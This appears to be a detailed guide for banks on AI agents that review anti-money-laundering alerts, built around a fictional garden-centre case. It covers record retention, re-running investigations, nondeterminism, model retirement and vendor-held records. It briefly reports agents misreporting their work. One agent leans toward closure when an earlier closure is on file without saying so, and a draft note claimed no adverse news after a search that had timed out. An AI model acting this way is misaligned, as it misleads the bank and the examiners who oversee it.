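The bank can say that the reasoning is text the model generated during the investigation, or a provider's summary of it. It can also say which of the reported searches appear in the log and which figures the records support. It shouldn't say "the agent closed the alert because cash was in line with last year", since neither the log nor the note establishes that this was the reason.

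With the invented test results, and assuming that an analyst later completed the news search, a careful answer on the garden centre might read:

"The agent retrieved both years' deposits, and the records support the figures in the note. It proposed seasonal trade as the explanation, and our analyst checked the deposits and agreed. When we tested this version of the agent on the same file, it closed the alert in 80 percent of runs, but in only 35 percent when we removed last year's figures. The comparison between years therefore normally influences the result, though we can't show that it decided the outcome of this particular run. We also found that the agent is more likely to close an alert when there is an earlier closure on file, usually without mentioning that influence, but this customer had no earlier alerts."

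The last two sentences are awkward for the bank to volunteer, but they make the rest more credible, and the examiner could ask for the test results anyway. They also show that the next alerts to check are closed ones on customers who had an earlier closure.

A bank that has run no such tests can still describe the agent's searches and show that the facts support closing the alert. But if the examiner asks whether the agent actually closed the alert for the reason it stated, the bank should answer that it doesn't know.

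The analyst's agreement matters because it gives the bank a reason for closing the alert that doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. If the analyst compared the deposits and found the explanation adequate, the examiner can question the analyst about that judgment. But the analyst spent only 51 seconds with the file, so it's doubtful that they really compared the deposits. When the agent closes the alert alone, the bank has to use the records to defend the closure and the agent's test results to defend relying on the agent.

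## Deciding what to keep and for how long

An examiner may ask about the closure of an alert years later, when the bank may have already deleted the log, perhaps because the law required it to. Retention laws set how long a bank must keep certain records. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, banks must also delete personal data once that period ends, with some exceptions. None of these laws mentions prompts or tool calls, so a bank has to work out which parts of an agent's log they cover.

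### Which records the rules cover

*Nature of records and retention period*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires US banks to keep Bank Secrecy Act records for five years and be able to produce them within a reasonable time. It applies only to records that another rule requires. The eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks* lists such records and has no entry for alert reviews. A separate rule, the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers SARs and their supporting documents.

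Sanctions records must be kept for twice as long. In March 2025 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) extended the period from five years to ten to match a new time limit for pursuing violations, as OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) explains. Only the number of years changed, according to America's Credit Unions' *OFAC's 10 Year Record Retention Requirement Begins on March 12th*. Banks must still keep a "full and accurate record" of each transaction subject to sanctions rules, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Extends Recordkeeping Requirement for Economic Sanctions Compliance to 10 Years*. The rule doesn't cover ordinary cash deposits like the garden centre's.

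In the UK, regulation 40 of the *Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* regulations (2017) requires firms to keep due-diligence documents and enough supporting records to reconstruct a transaction. From 10 July 2027, the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation also requires banks to keep a record of each assessment of whether activity is suspicious, even if they file no report.

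Singapore's rules are in MAS Notice 626. MAS amended its anti-money-laundering notices with effect from July 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Significant AML Developments in Singapore* (2025), so a bank should check the current wording. A Hong Kong Legislative Council paper from January 2018 proposed shortening the retention period from six years to at least five. The ordinance now has the shorter period, but older bank policies may still use six years.

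| Rule | Period | What starts the clock | Records covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US general rule | 5 years | Not specified | Records that other Bank Secrecy Act rules require |
| US SAR rule | 5 years | Filing of the SAR | The SAR and its supporting documents |
| US sanctions rule | 10 years | The transaction, or the release of blocked property | A full record of each transaction subject to sanctions rules |
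| UK Money Laundering Regulations | 5 years, with a 10-year cap for transactions in a continuing relationship | End of the relationship, or completion of a one-off transaction | Due-diligence documents; records needed to reconstruct transactions |
| EU regulation, from 10 July 2027 | 5 years, plus up to 5 more if an authority requires it | End of the relationship, a one-off transaction, or refusal of either | Due-diligence documents; transaction records; assessments of suspicion, with or without a report |
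| Singapore Notice 626 | At least 5 years | End of the relationship for customer files and analysis; completion for transactions | Customer files; results of analysis; records needed to explain and reconstruct transactions |
| Hong Kong ordinance, Schedule 2 | At least 5 years | End of the relationship for customer files; completion for transactions | Identity documents; account files and correspondence; transaction records |

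The starting dates can make a large difference. Suppose a German bank closes an alert on a garden centre in May 2028 and the customer leaves in 2040. The bank must keep its assessment until 2045, seventeen years after it closed the alert. No federal rule sets a date for the same alert in Texas.

### An alert that led to a SAR

US guidance is fairly clear about which records support a SAR. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Supporting Documentation* (2007) defines supporting documentation as every document or record that helped the bank decide it had to file. Examples include transaction records, account-opening information, recordings and emails. The bank has to identify these documents when it files, but a record can qualify even if the SAR narrative doesn't mention it.

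Suppose the agent had found that last year's deposits were all well above $10,000 and had recommended a SAR. The deposits it retrieved would clearly be supporting documentation, and so would the draft note if an analyst relied on it. It is less clear whether the intermediate reasoning would count. One argument for including it is that it preceded a recommendation the bank followed. But FinCEN's examples are mostly evidence about the customer, and the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation. The standing instructions in the prompt are the least likely to qualify because they are the same for every alert.

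A cautious bank might label the whole log as supporting documentation, but that could remove privacy protections from the records of customers who have no connection to the suspicion. The Right to Financial Privacy Act generally requires legal process and notice to the customer before a bank gives customer records to a government agency. FinCEN states that neither requirement applies to supporting documentation. The garden centre's log includes 38 counterparties, some of whom may be unconnected customers of the same bank.

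The bank should label the relevant tool results, the case note and the approval as supporting documentation, and keep the rest of the log separately for at least as long. Its lawyers should approve which records go in each group, because a record that helped the bank decide is supporting documentation whatever its label.

In Singapore, the log can also show whether the bank reported on time. According to Clifford Chance, under MAS's guidelines a bank should file a report within five business days of first establishing suspicion, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The log's timestamps help to show when that period began. In Hong Kong, the Law Society of Hong Kong's *What are the Record Keeping requirements* advises lawyers to keep records of a reported transaction under investigation until the authority confirms that the case has closed. That would be sensible for banks too.

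### An alert that the bank closed

In the United States, no retention rule clearly covers the agent's log for a closed alert. Under the October 2025 answer on decisions not to file, the bank doesn't have to write a note, so it would be odd if it had to keep the reasoning that the note would have recorded. A bank could therefore lawfully delete the log after a month, unless its own policy, a regulator's order or a legal dispute required it to keep the log longer. Other rules would still require it to keep many records of the underlying transactions. But deleting the log that early would leave the bank with little to show the independent testers, who usually come every 12 to 18 months.

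The UK regulations cover "documents and information obtained" for due diligence, which includes monitoring a customer's transactions. The agent's tool results are information the bank obtained, but the bank could argue that the agent's reasoning and draft note fall outside the rule because the model generated them.

The EU wording is broader, requiring the record to include the "information and circumstances considered" and the result. Under Article 69, reproduced in Springlex's *Reporting of suspicions* (2024), a bank must assess its customers' activity against any relevant information it has. An alert review seems to be such an assessment, even if it ends at Level 1.

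An EU bank could reasonably keep only the case note if it reliably listed what the agent considered, but the garden centre's draft reported no adverse news after a search that had failed. The tool calls are much better evidence of what the agent considered. The bank probably doesn't have to keep intermediate reasoning in itself, but if the agent summarised thirteen months of transactions and then worked from the summary, the summary was part of the information it considered.

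The EU regulation also prohibits the bank from redacting these records, so it can't black out counterparties' names to protect privacy. The bank may store references instead of copies, but only if it can provide the information immediately and nobody can alter it. It therefore can't rely on a reference to a customer profile that staff later update, but a reference to a locked snapshot of the profile should be acceptable.

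In Singapore, "results of any analysis" covers the findings in the case note but does not clearly cover the steps that led to them. Hong Kong's requirement to set out findings in writing suggests a similar limit. In both places, a bank can probably choose whether to keep prompts and intermediate reasoning, but it is more likely to be required to keep the tool results it relied on.

### An alert that the bank reopens

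Suppose police arrest Larkfield's owner in January 2029, and the bank reopens the alert and files a SAR on 12 February. Until then, no federal rule sets a retention date for the 2026 log. If the log helps the bank decide to file, it becomes supporting documentation, and the bank must keep it until February 2034. If the bank had deleted the log in 2028 under a written schedule, it probably wouldn't have broken any rule, but it would have lost the best evidence of what it did in 2026.

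The old log could also hurt the bank by showing that the agent retrieved the suspicious facts three years earlier, which could make the 2029 SAR late. Deleting the log after the arrest for that reason could amount to obstruction.

The bank should record the second review as a new investigation linked to the first, and leave the first log unchanged. If the second review also closes the alert, the bank should keep both files until the later one expires, since the second note may rely on the first.

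### Whether the EU AI Act's logging duties apply

An agent that reviews money-laundering alerts probably isn't a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, though vendors sometimes cite the Act as a reason to buy audit-trail software. For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic logging, and both the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

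Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses. The main financial ones are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. The creditworthiness entry doesn't cover the agent, because the agent doesn't assess anyone's credit. The entry also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, but the agent falls outside it whether or not money laundering counts as fraud.

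Annex III also includes some systems used by the police or on their behalf. A bank that investigates alerts to meet its own legal duty is probably not acting for the police. The Act's preamble also places administrative analysis by financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive banks' reports, outside the law-enforcement category.

The answer could change if the bank also used the system to rate borrowers. Even then, the six-month minimum is much shorter than the retention periods under money-laundering rules.

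The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation affects these agents more directly. Under Article 76, a bank may adopt decisions made by an AI system if the system uses only data obtained through customer due diligence. A person must be meaningfully involved in decisions to refuse or end a customer relationship, or to change the level of due diligence. The customer can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious transaction report. Closing an alert isn't one of the decisions that require a person's involvement. But if the bank later closed the garden centre's account because of the agent's findings, it would need the log to explain why.

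### Storage costs little

If a bank runs 40,000 investigations a year and each log takes up 2 MB, it will need 80 GB of storage a year, or 400 GB over five years. The garden centre's log would be about 2 MB if the software stored every prompt in full, because its 340 KB of transactions would appear once as a tool result and again in each of the five later prompts. Storing only the new text in each prompt would reduce the log to about 0.5 MB.

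At an assumed ten cents per gigabyte per month, which is above common cloud prices, storing 400 GB costs $40 a month, and three copies would cost $120. A bank that has to keep records until long after customers leave might accumulate twenty years of logs, or 1.6 terabytes, which would cost $160 a month for one copy. Scanned documents could multiply these figures several times, but the cost would still be small for a bank.

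Storage is a poor reason to delete anything from logs of this size. When OFAC doubled its retention period, one commenter asked for a delay so that businesses could acquire more storage. OFAC refused, noting that businesses had already had months to prepare.

People's time is much more expensive. If a court ordered the bank to produce one year's logs and lawyers spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 6,700 hours.

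### The arguments over keeping everything

The best reason to keep complete logs is that regulators can question a decision years later. FinCEN generally has six years from a transaction to impose a civil penalty, so a bank that deletes its records after five may have no evidence to defend itself with in the sixth. Complete logs also let a bank find every alert that a faulty version of its agent closed.

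Personal data law is the strongest objection in Europe to keeping everything forever. A UK bank must delete personal data it obtained for the Money Laundering Regulations once the retention period expires, unless another law or a court case requires the bank to keep it, the customer consents to the bank keeping it, or the bank reasonably expects to need it for legal proceedings. The EU regulation imposes a similar duty. Keeping everything forever would breach both.

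The ten-year US sanctions rule can conflict with these duties. Suppose a customer of a bank subject to both US and EU law makes a sanctions-related payment in 2029 and leaves in 2030. The EU regulation would require the bank to delete the personal data in 2035, but the US rule would require it to keep a record of the payment until 2039. The EU regulation allows longer periods under other EU or national law, which probably doesn't include US law. OFAC acknowledges the tension and says it considers conflicts of law when it assesses an apparent violation, which may reduce a penalty but doesn't exempt the bank. A bank in this position needs legal advice on the affected transactions and should not extend the ten-year period to every alert.

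A log is a security risk because it gathers a customer's transactions, counterparties and earlier alerts in one place, which makes it more useful to a thief than most of the systems the data came from. It may also reveal that the bank filed a suspicious activity report (SAR), which the bank must keep confidential.

The confidentiality rule gives only partial protection in litigation. A US bank must refuse to disclose a SAR, or information that would reveal that one exists, even under subpoena. But the rule does not prohibit disclosure of the underlying facts and documents. Someone who lost money to a fraud run through the garden centre could sue the bank and ask for the transactions the agent retrieved, and perhaps for parts of the log.

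Drafts make lawyers particularly nervous. An intermediate output might describe the deposits as "consistent with structuring" a few seconds before the model proposed closure, and the victim's lawyer would quote it. However, a careful investigation should consider structuring and then explain why the evidence doesn't support it. Drafts can also help the bank by showing that the analyst checked the agent's work, for example if the agent wrote "No adverse news found" and the analyst corrected this after rerunning the search.

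It seems best to record everything at first, restrict who can open it, and delete it on dates fixed in advance. If the bank instead deleted only the drafts that contradicted its final notes, a court or examiner would reasonably suspect it of hiding something.

### A schedule for a US bank

The periods below are proposals, except for the ten-year sanctions rule. Seven years covers FinCEN's six-year limit with a one-year margin, and two years leaves time for at least one round of independent testing.

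| Record | Closed alert | Alert that led to a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Case note, disposition, approvals and evidence links | 7 years from closure | 7 years from filing |
| Tool calls with full results | 7 years from closure | 7 years from filing |
| Intermediate outputs, drafts and stated reasoning | 7 years if a later step or a person used them; otherwise 2 years | 7 years from filing |
| Prompt versions, tool descriptions, policies and test results | Until the last log that depends on them expires | Until the last log that depends on them expires |
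| Transactions subject to US sanctions rules | 10 years from the transaction | 10 years from the transaction, or 7 from filing if later |
| Hashes and records of deletion | Until the last log in the chain expires | Until the last log in the chain expires |
| Engineers' temporary copies | 30 days | 30 days |

Prompt versions and policies need special care because thousands of investigations can depend on one file. If the bank deletes prompt version 41, it can no longer show what instructions the agent had for any alert the agent handled with that version. These files contain little or no personal data, so the bank rarely has a reason to delete them early.

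An EU bank would replace the seven-year periods for case notes, approvals and tool results with five years from the end of the customer relationship, then delete the personal data. A UK bank would do much the same, but would apply the ten-year cap to transaction records in a continuing relationship. Under data-protection law in both places, organisations should not keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, which supports the shorter period for reasoning that nobody used.

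EU banks should also keep the analyst's approval with the findings. The regulation lets banks in a formal partnership share AI-generated information only if the process that generated it had adequate human oversight. A record that an analyst confirmed a closure after 51 seconds might not show adequate oversight.

### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends deletion of records that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. The bank has to impose one when it reasonably expects either, which may be well before anyone files a claim. US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have preserved.

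Banks usually apply a hold by customer name or account number. With an agent, they also need to apply one by agent version, because a fault in one version may affect every alert it closed. If the software can't select "all alerts closed by agent version 3.2", the bank may have to suspend all deletion.

A hold on deletion should have an owner and a review date, because otherwise it can last indefinitely. The UK regulations expressly allow a bank to keep data that it reasonably believes it needs for legal proceedings. The EU regulation lets authorities require up to five more years of retention in individual cases, but it has no equally general exception for a bank's own lawsuits, so an EU bank has to look for one in other law.

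### Copies at the model provider

A bank shouldn't rely on its model provider's copy of the prompts and outputs. In 2025 OpenAI usually kept data sent through its API for up to 30 days, although some features stored it for longer. Anthropic's default was similarly short, and both companies offered to keep almost nothing for some customers. These terms change and vary by contract, so the bank should check its own contract.

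A 30-day retention limit is too short because an examiner may ask about an alert years after it closes. So the software has to copy each prompt and output into the bank's own log during the investigation.

A provider can also keep data for longer than the bank expects. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, and that duty lasted until September. The order did not cover customers with a zero-retention arrangement, but a bank without one could have been unable to keep a promise to delete personal data on a certain date.

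### Moving records to a new system

Over seven years or more, a bank will probably replace its case-management system at least once. Throughout that period, US rules require the bank to produce the records within a reasonable time, so a backup that only the old software can read may not be enough.

Converting the logs to a new format can make them look tampered with, because rewriting a date or renaming a field changes the entry's hash and breaks the chain. The bank should keep the original files unchanged and build a separate searchable copy. It should also preserve the old record identifiers, or the evidence links in thousands of case notes will stop working.

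Before switching off the old system, staff should compare the number of entries in both systems, verify the hash chains again, and open a sample of old cases from start to finish. They also need to transfer the deletion dates and legal holds. Otherwise the new system may keep the garden centre's log forever, or delete it in the middle of a lawsuit. Staff should check old backups too, because restoring one can bring back personal data that the bank has already deleted.

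## Reconstructing or re-running an old investigation

A bank that still has its logs can respond to an examiner's question about an old alert by reconstructing the investigation or re-executing it. Reconstruction uses stored records to show what happened, without running the model. Re-execution runs the model again on the stored inputs to see whether it reaches the same disposition.

The question "Why did you close this alert?" is about one event, so answering it requires reconstruction. For Larkfield Gardens, that event took place on the morning of 19 May 2026. A new run is a second investigation, and if it also ends in closure, the bank learns that the agent tends to close this file, but not what the agent retrieved or missed in May.

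Re-execution is useful for testing the agent. It shows how much a disposition depends on chance and whether a new version behaves like the old one, and counterfactual tests need it as a baseline. It also requires much more than reconstruction:

| | Reconstruction | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What happened in this investigation? | What does the agent usually do with this file? |
| Model | Its name and version | The same model in working order |
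| Prompt, settings and policy | Copies that a person can read | Copies that the original agent software can load |
| Tool results | Stored results | Stored results, plus a rule for queries the agent didn't make the first time |
| Outcome | The same every time | May vary |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) separates a live re-run, in which the agent queries the real systems again, from a controlled replay, in which the tester supplies frozen data. Larkfield's news search timed out, so a replay should return the same timeout for the same search. A replay also needs a rule for queries the original run didn't make, which is easy to overlook. If the agent searches for "Larkfield Gardens Ltd" this time, no stored answer matches. An empty list would look like a search that ran and found nothing, so it is safer to return an error or stop the run.

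### Why a second run can differ

Sampling is the best-known cause. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable word, which should produce the same text every time. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default, so a bank using them couldn't use the zero setting in Larkfield's log.

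Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text either, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Notes & Learnings* (2025) gives an example in a 16-bit number format, which has no room for decimals between 1,024 and 2,048. The task is to add 1,230, 23.4 and 23.4:

- Starting from the left, 1,230 + 23.4 is 1,253.4, which the computer rounds to 1,253. Adding 23.4 gives 1,276.4, which it rounds to 1,276.
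- Starting from the right, 23.4 + 23.4 is 46.8. Adding 1,230 gives 1,276.8, which it rounds to 1,277.

A language model does an enormous number of such additions for each word. If two words are almost equally probable, a small difference in rounding can change which one ranks higher.

The order of additions changes because a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. The software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. So in principle, the wording of Larkfield's case note could depend on how many other people were using the model at 09:14.

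*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identified this as the main cause. The researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different responses. After they replaced the calculations that depended on batch size with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

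Many of the eighty texts may differ only in phrasing. But an agent acts on its own text, and a different word in a search query can change what it finds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a model's response can change the reasoning that follows. Changing the number or type of graphics processors also changes the output, so a bank that replaces its hardware may get different results from the same model.

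The remaining causes are changes made after the first run. The bank may have edited the prompt or lost the old version. For example, OpenAI is closing its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, so a bank that kept its prompts only there has to copy them out. Staff may have updated the customer's profile. News pages also change. If police arrest Larkfield's owner in January 2029, a live re-run that February would find the reports and probably escalate the alert. That result would not help anyone assess the 2026 closure, because the arrest had not happened yet.

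### Models retire before the records expire

Within two years, a bank that rents its model will usually lose the ability to re-run an investigation. The table takes each model's start date from its version name and its end date from the providers' schedules from October and November 2026.

| Model | Version date | Shutdown | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
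| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

Suppose Larkfield's agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model would shut down about six months after the closure, so if the bank kept the log for five years, the log would outlast the model by almost four and a half years. Newer models aren't guaranteed for much longer, since Anthropic doesn't commit to keeping any model on its list available past 7 October 2027.

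Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced GPT-4.1's shutdown only three months ahead. A bank should therefore plan for the shorter period.

Customers may keep some access to a model after it is retired, but not reliably enough to promise an examiner a re-run in 2031. OpenAI says customers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and hopes to make old models available again, but customers can't run them in the meantime. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which also offer Claude, set their own retirement dates.

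The notice period is the last good opportunity to re-run past investigations. The bank can run a sample of past alerts several times on both the old and the new model, using stored tool results, and keep the comparison. If an examiner later asks whether the old agent was more likely to close cash alerts, the bank will already have evidence that it could no longer generate by then.

### How often financial agents repeat their decisions

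*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measured how often models produce the same output when a financial task is rerun. It tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about company filings, summarising information for clients, and turning questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for 480 runs in total. At temperature zero, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, produced identical text in all 16 runs of every task. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 2 of 16 runs (12.5 percent) on each task.

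Khatchadourian and Franco's data don't establish their conclusion that banks should use small models for regulated work. Thinking Machines Lab got identical responses from a model about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B by changing the software that served it, so size doesn't prevent consistent output. The test also counts a changed comma as a failure, though such a change matters little for an alert's disposition. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite.

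*Replayable Financial Agents* is more relevant to alerts because it compares decisions. Khatchadourian wrote 50 synthetic transaction alerts and gave agents three tools: a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score. Agents had to dismiss, investigate or escalate each alert. The percentages below are the share of alerts on which every run produced the same decision.

| Model | Runs per alert | Same decision | Same tools in the same order |
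|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (44 alerts) | 3 | 68% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% |

The more runs a test includes, the less likely they are all to agree. If an agent makes one decision 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, the chance that all runs agree is 73 percent with three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³) and 43 percent with eight. GPT-OSS 20B's 86 percent over eight runs therefore shows more consistency than Sonnet's 82 percent over three. Some of the agreement may also be artificial, because the software recorded "investigate" whenever it couldn't read an agent's decision.

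Newer models may not be much steadier than older ones, despite high reported agreement rates. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 50 alerts and 50 problems with financial data, and reports agreement rates of 95 and 94 percent. These rates are the average share of runs that gave the most common decision, so a case that splits two to one still scores 67 percent. If all the splits were two to one, Terra changed its decision on about 15 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 on about 17 percent. Sonnet 4 also changed its decision on 17 percent of cases across the same two types of task.

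The agents' searches varied far more than their decisions. Terra made the same tool calls with the same inputs and results about 52 percent of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 45 percent of the time. In one case, Sonnet 5 looked up earlier fixes in all three runs. Two runs found an entry covering 50 earlier cases, but the third used a slightly different search term and found no history. All three runs escalated, so someone who compared only the decisions would have missed the failed search.

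Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. In another part of *DFAH-Bench*, two AI checkers judged whether a banking assistant was allowed to take certain actions, with three attempts at each of 108 invented situations. The more consistent checker gave its most common verdict 98.7 percent of the time, but only 54.5 percent of its verdicts matched the written rules. The other was less consistent, at 93.1 percent, but matched the rules 82.6 percent of the time.

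All of these cases were synthetic, and Khatchadourian wrote many of them to test particular branches of the task. Ordinary bank alerts may produce steadier decisions, which a bank can check by re-running its own alerts.

### Twenty re-runs of the garden centre

Suppose the bank replays Larkfield's file 20 times before its model retires, with the same prompt and stored results, and gets 18 closures and 2 escalations. The closure rate is 90 percent, but 20 runs is a small sample. The simplest formula for a 95 percent interval would give an upper limit of 103 percent. Khatchadourian and Franco use the Wilson interval, which doesn't have this problem:

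(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With an observed rate p of 0.9, n of 20 and z of 1.96, the interval runs from 70 to 97 percent. It includes the 80 percent closure rate from the invented test of 200 runs on this file. An agent with that rate would close at least 18 of 20 about one time in five.

The result shows that the agent usually closes the alert when given this file, so the original decision was probably not unusual. It doesn't show that closing the alert was right, since the agent could make the same mistake 18 times. It also doesn't show why the agent closed the alert in May.

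The notes from the two escalations are the most useful part of the re-runs, and the bank should read them before reporting that the results were "90 percent consistent." If both notes cite the same-day deposits at different branches, the agent has found a fact that the original note left out, and the bank should reopen the alert. If the agent misread a date in both, the bank has found a fault in the agent but no new reason to suspect Larkfield.

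### Two percent of 40,000 closures

Even a small reversal rate affects many alerts across a whole bank. If the agent closes 40,000 alerts a year, and re-running each closure once changes the disposition in 2 percent of them, 800 alerts are affected. In *DFAH-Bench*, 5 to 6 percent of runs departed from the most common decision. A reversal rate of 5 percent would affect 2,000 alerts.

The bank can estimate how often a re-run changes the outcome by testing a sample. If it re-runs a random 1,000 of the 40,000 closures and 20 change, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the rate is about 1.3 to 3.1 percent, or roughly 520 to 1,230 closures.

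A second re-run of all 40,000 alerts could reverse a different 800, so the 800 reversals should not be counted as 800 errors. How much the two sets overlap depends on how the uncertainty is spread across the alerts. If 8,000 alerts each have a 10 percent chance of changing and the rest never change, each re-run would reverse about 800, but only about 80 alerts would be reversed both times. If instead 1,000 alerts each have an 80 percent chance of changing, each re-run would still reverse about 800, and about 640 would be reversed both times. For those 1,000 alerts the original closure was the unlikely outcome, so an analyst should review them first.

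The bank can tell the two situations apart by re-running the 800 reversed alerts another ten times each. At Starling's reported 17 seconds per alert, one copy of the agent would need about 38 hours.

An examiner has no obvious reason to object to variation alone. The OCC's framework allows for systems whose outputs vary from run to run, and two human analysts can also disagree about a file. A bank would find it harder to defend not knowing how often results change between runs, or leaving alerts closed when it knows they usually escalate on a re-run.

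### What each remedy costs

No single remedy deals with all the causes of variation:

| Remedy | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions, meaning requests for a dated model rather than a general name | Almost nothing until the bank has to move to a new version and retest | Retirement, sampling and rounding |
| An open-weight model on the bank's own servers | Hardware and specialist staff; perhaps a weaker model | Sampling and rounding, and changes when the hardware changes |
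| Stored tool results | A test environment that can answer from them | Queries the agent didn't make the first time |
| Deterministic serving | Slower responses or more hardware | Retirement, edited prompts and changed data |
| Fixed rules for the final decision | Writing and maintaining the rules; less room for judgement | Variation in the evidence that the agent gathers |

Stored tool results and pinned versions are the easiest to justify, because reconstruction needs the results and version names anyway. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so no provider can withdraw the bank's copy. The 235-billion-parameter model in the Thinking Machines experiment would take up about 470 GB at two bytes per parameter, which would cost $47 a month to store at ten cents per gigabyte. Running the model every day would be more expensive, but the bank could rent processors only when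 it needed a re-run. It would also have to preserve the serving software.

Deterministic serving has become more efficient, but estimates of how much it slows a system down vary widely. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving software SGLang, reports sending prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model 50 times under varying conditions. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one, with an average slowdown of 34 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one deterministic request can slow down every other request in its batch and cut the server's output by 56 percent.

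*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported response times 4 to 17 percent longer than normal, while existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. A tenfold slowdown would lengthen a 17-second investigation to just under three minutes, which is fast enough to meet any filing deadline, but a bank with thousands of alerts would need more hardware.

*Vosti* (2026) reports that even the "deterministic" modes of SGLang and a rival program, vLLM, gave mismatched results when the tests varied things other than batch size, such as how the server split up a long prompt. Thirteen months of transactions make a long prompt, so a bank should test these modes with its own long files.

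The more serious limitation for old alerts is that the bank must have used deterministic serving for the original run. If Larkfield's investigation ran on an ordinary server, a deterministic re-run will give the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer from May. To be able to repeat any investigation exactly, the bank therefore has to use deterministic serving for all of them, at extra cost. Since the log already records what happened, few banks will find this worthwhile for examinations alone. It may still be worthwhile for testing, where engineers want to know that a different result came from their change and not from the server.

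The agent can gather the evidence and leave the final decision to ordinary code, which applies rules to a few stored values. One rule might forbid closing an alert if the customer deposited cash at two branches on one day and hadn't done so in the previous year. If the bank keeps that rule, anyone can run it on Larkfield's stored deposits in 2031 and get the same result. But rules can be crude, and in the trial by Torres and colleagues they raised far more false alarms than the full language-model system.

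Requiring the agent to run the same searches every time may also help. In one *DFAH-Bench* check, two small models always had to make the same four lookups, and in all 792 usable runs each model repeated its decision, wording and tool calls exactly. The models ran locally on simple reconciliation cases, so this consistency can't be attributed to the fixed lookups alone. A bank that fixes every search also loses most of the benefit of using an agent, which is its ability to follow up on what it finds.

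A cheaper compromise is to run each investigation three times and let the agent close the alert only if all three runs end in closure. An alert like Larkfield's, which the agent closes in 90 percent of runs, would be closed 73 percent of the time and otherwise go to an analyst, while one that the agent closes in 99 percent of runs would be closed 97 percent of the time. This triples the computing cost and sends more borderline alerts to analysts, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the agent makes in every run.

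## Getting examiners the records a vendor holds

A bank that rents its agent may not have the records it needs to reconstruct an old investigation. Suppose Larkfield's bank rents its agent from a fictional vendor, Tarnwood, which sends each prompt to a model that another company developed and runs. The bank, Tarnwood and the model developer then each hold part of the investigation's records, and the bank has no contract with the developer.

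### Who holds what

In the table, system instructions are the part of the prompt that is the same for every alert. Hidden reasoning is text that a model generates before its answer and that the developer doesn't pass on in full.

| Record | Usual holder | Who can give it to an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, transactions and customer file | Bank | Bank |
| Final case note and analyst's confirmation | Bank, or Tarnwood if analysts work in its software | Bank or Tarnwood |
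| Prompts for this alert, tool results and errors | Tarnwood; the developer for a short time | Tarnwood, unless the bank has copies |
| System instructions | Tarnwood | Tarnwood |
| Validation reports on the agent | Tarnwood | Tarnwood; the bank for any tests of its own |
| Model documentation | Developer | Anyone for the published parts; the developer for the rest |
| Hidden reasoning | Developer, until it deletes the text | Possibly nobody |

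The bank can fill some of the gaps from its own records. Its database log can show that the agent asked for thirteen months of Larkfield's transactions on the morning of 19 May. But Tarnwood ran the news search through its own account with a news supplier, so the most important entry in the file, the search's timeout, appears only in Tarnwood's log.

The bank and Tarnwood may never have had the hidden reasoning, and once the developer deletes it, no legal power can recover it. The loss is tolerable because even the full text might not show what caused the decision.

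Who holds the records depends on how Tarnwood runs the model. If Tarnwood uses a cloud company's service, that company may hold the prompts and the developer may never receive them. If it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer has no records of the case. A bank should therefore ask where each prompt goes before negotiating who must keep it.

### What US supervisors can demand

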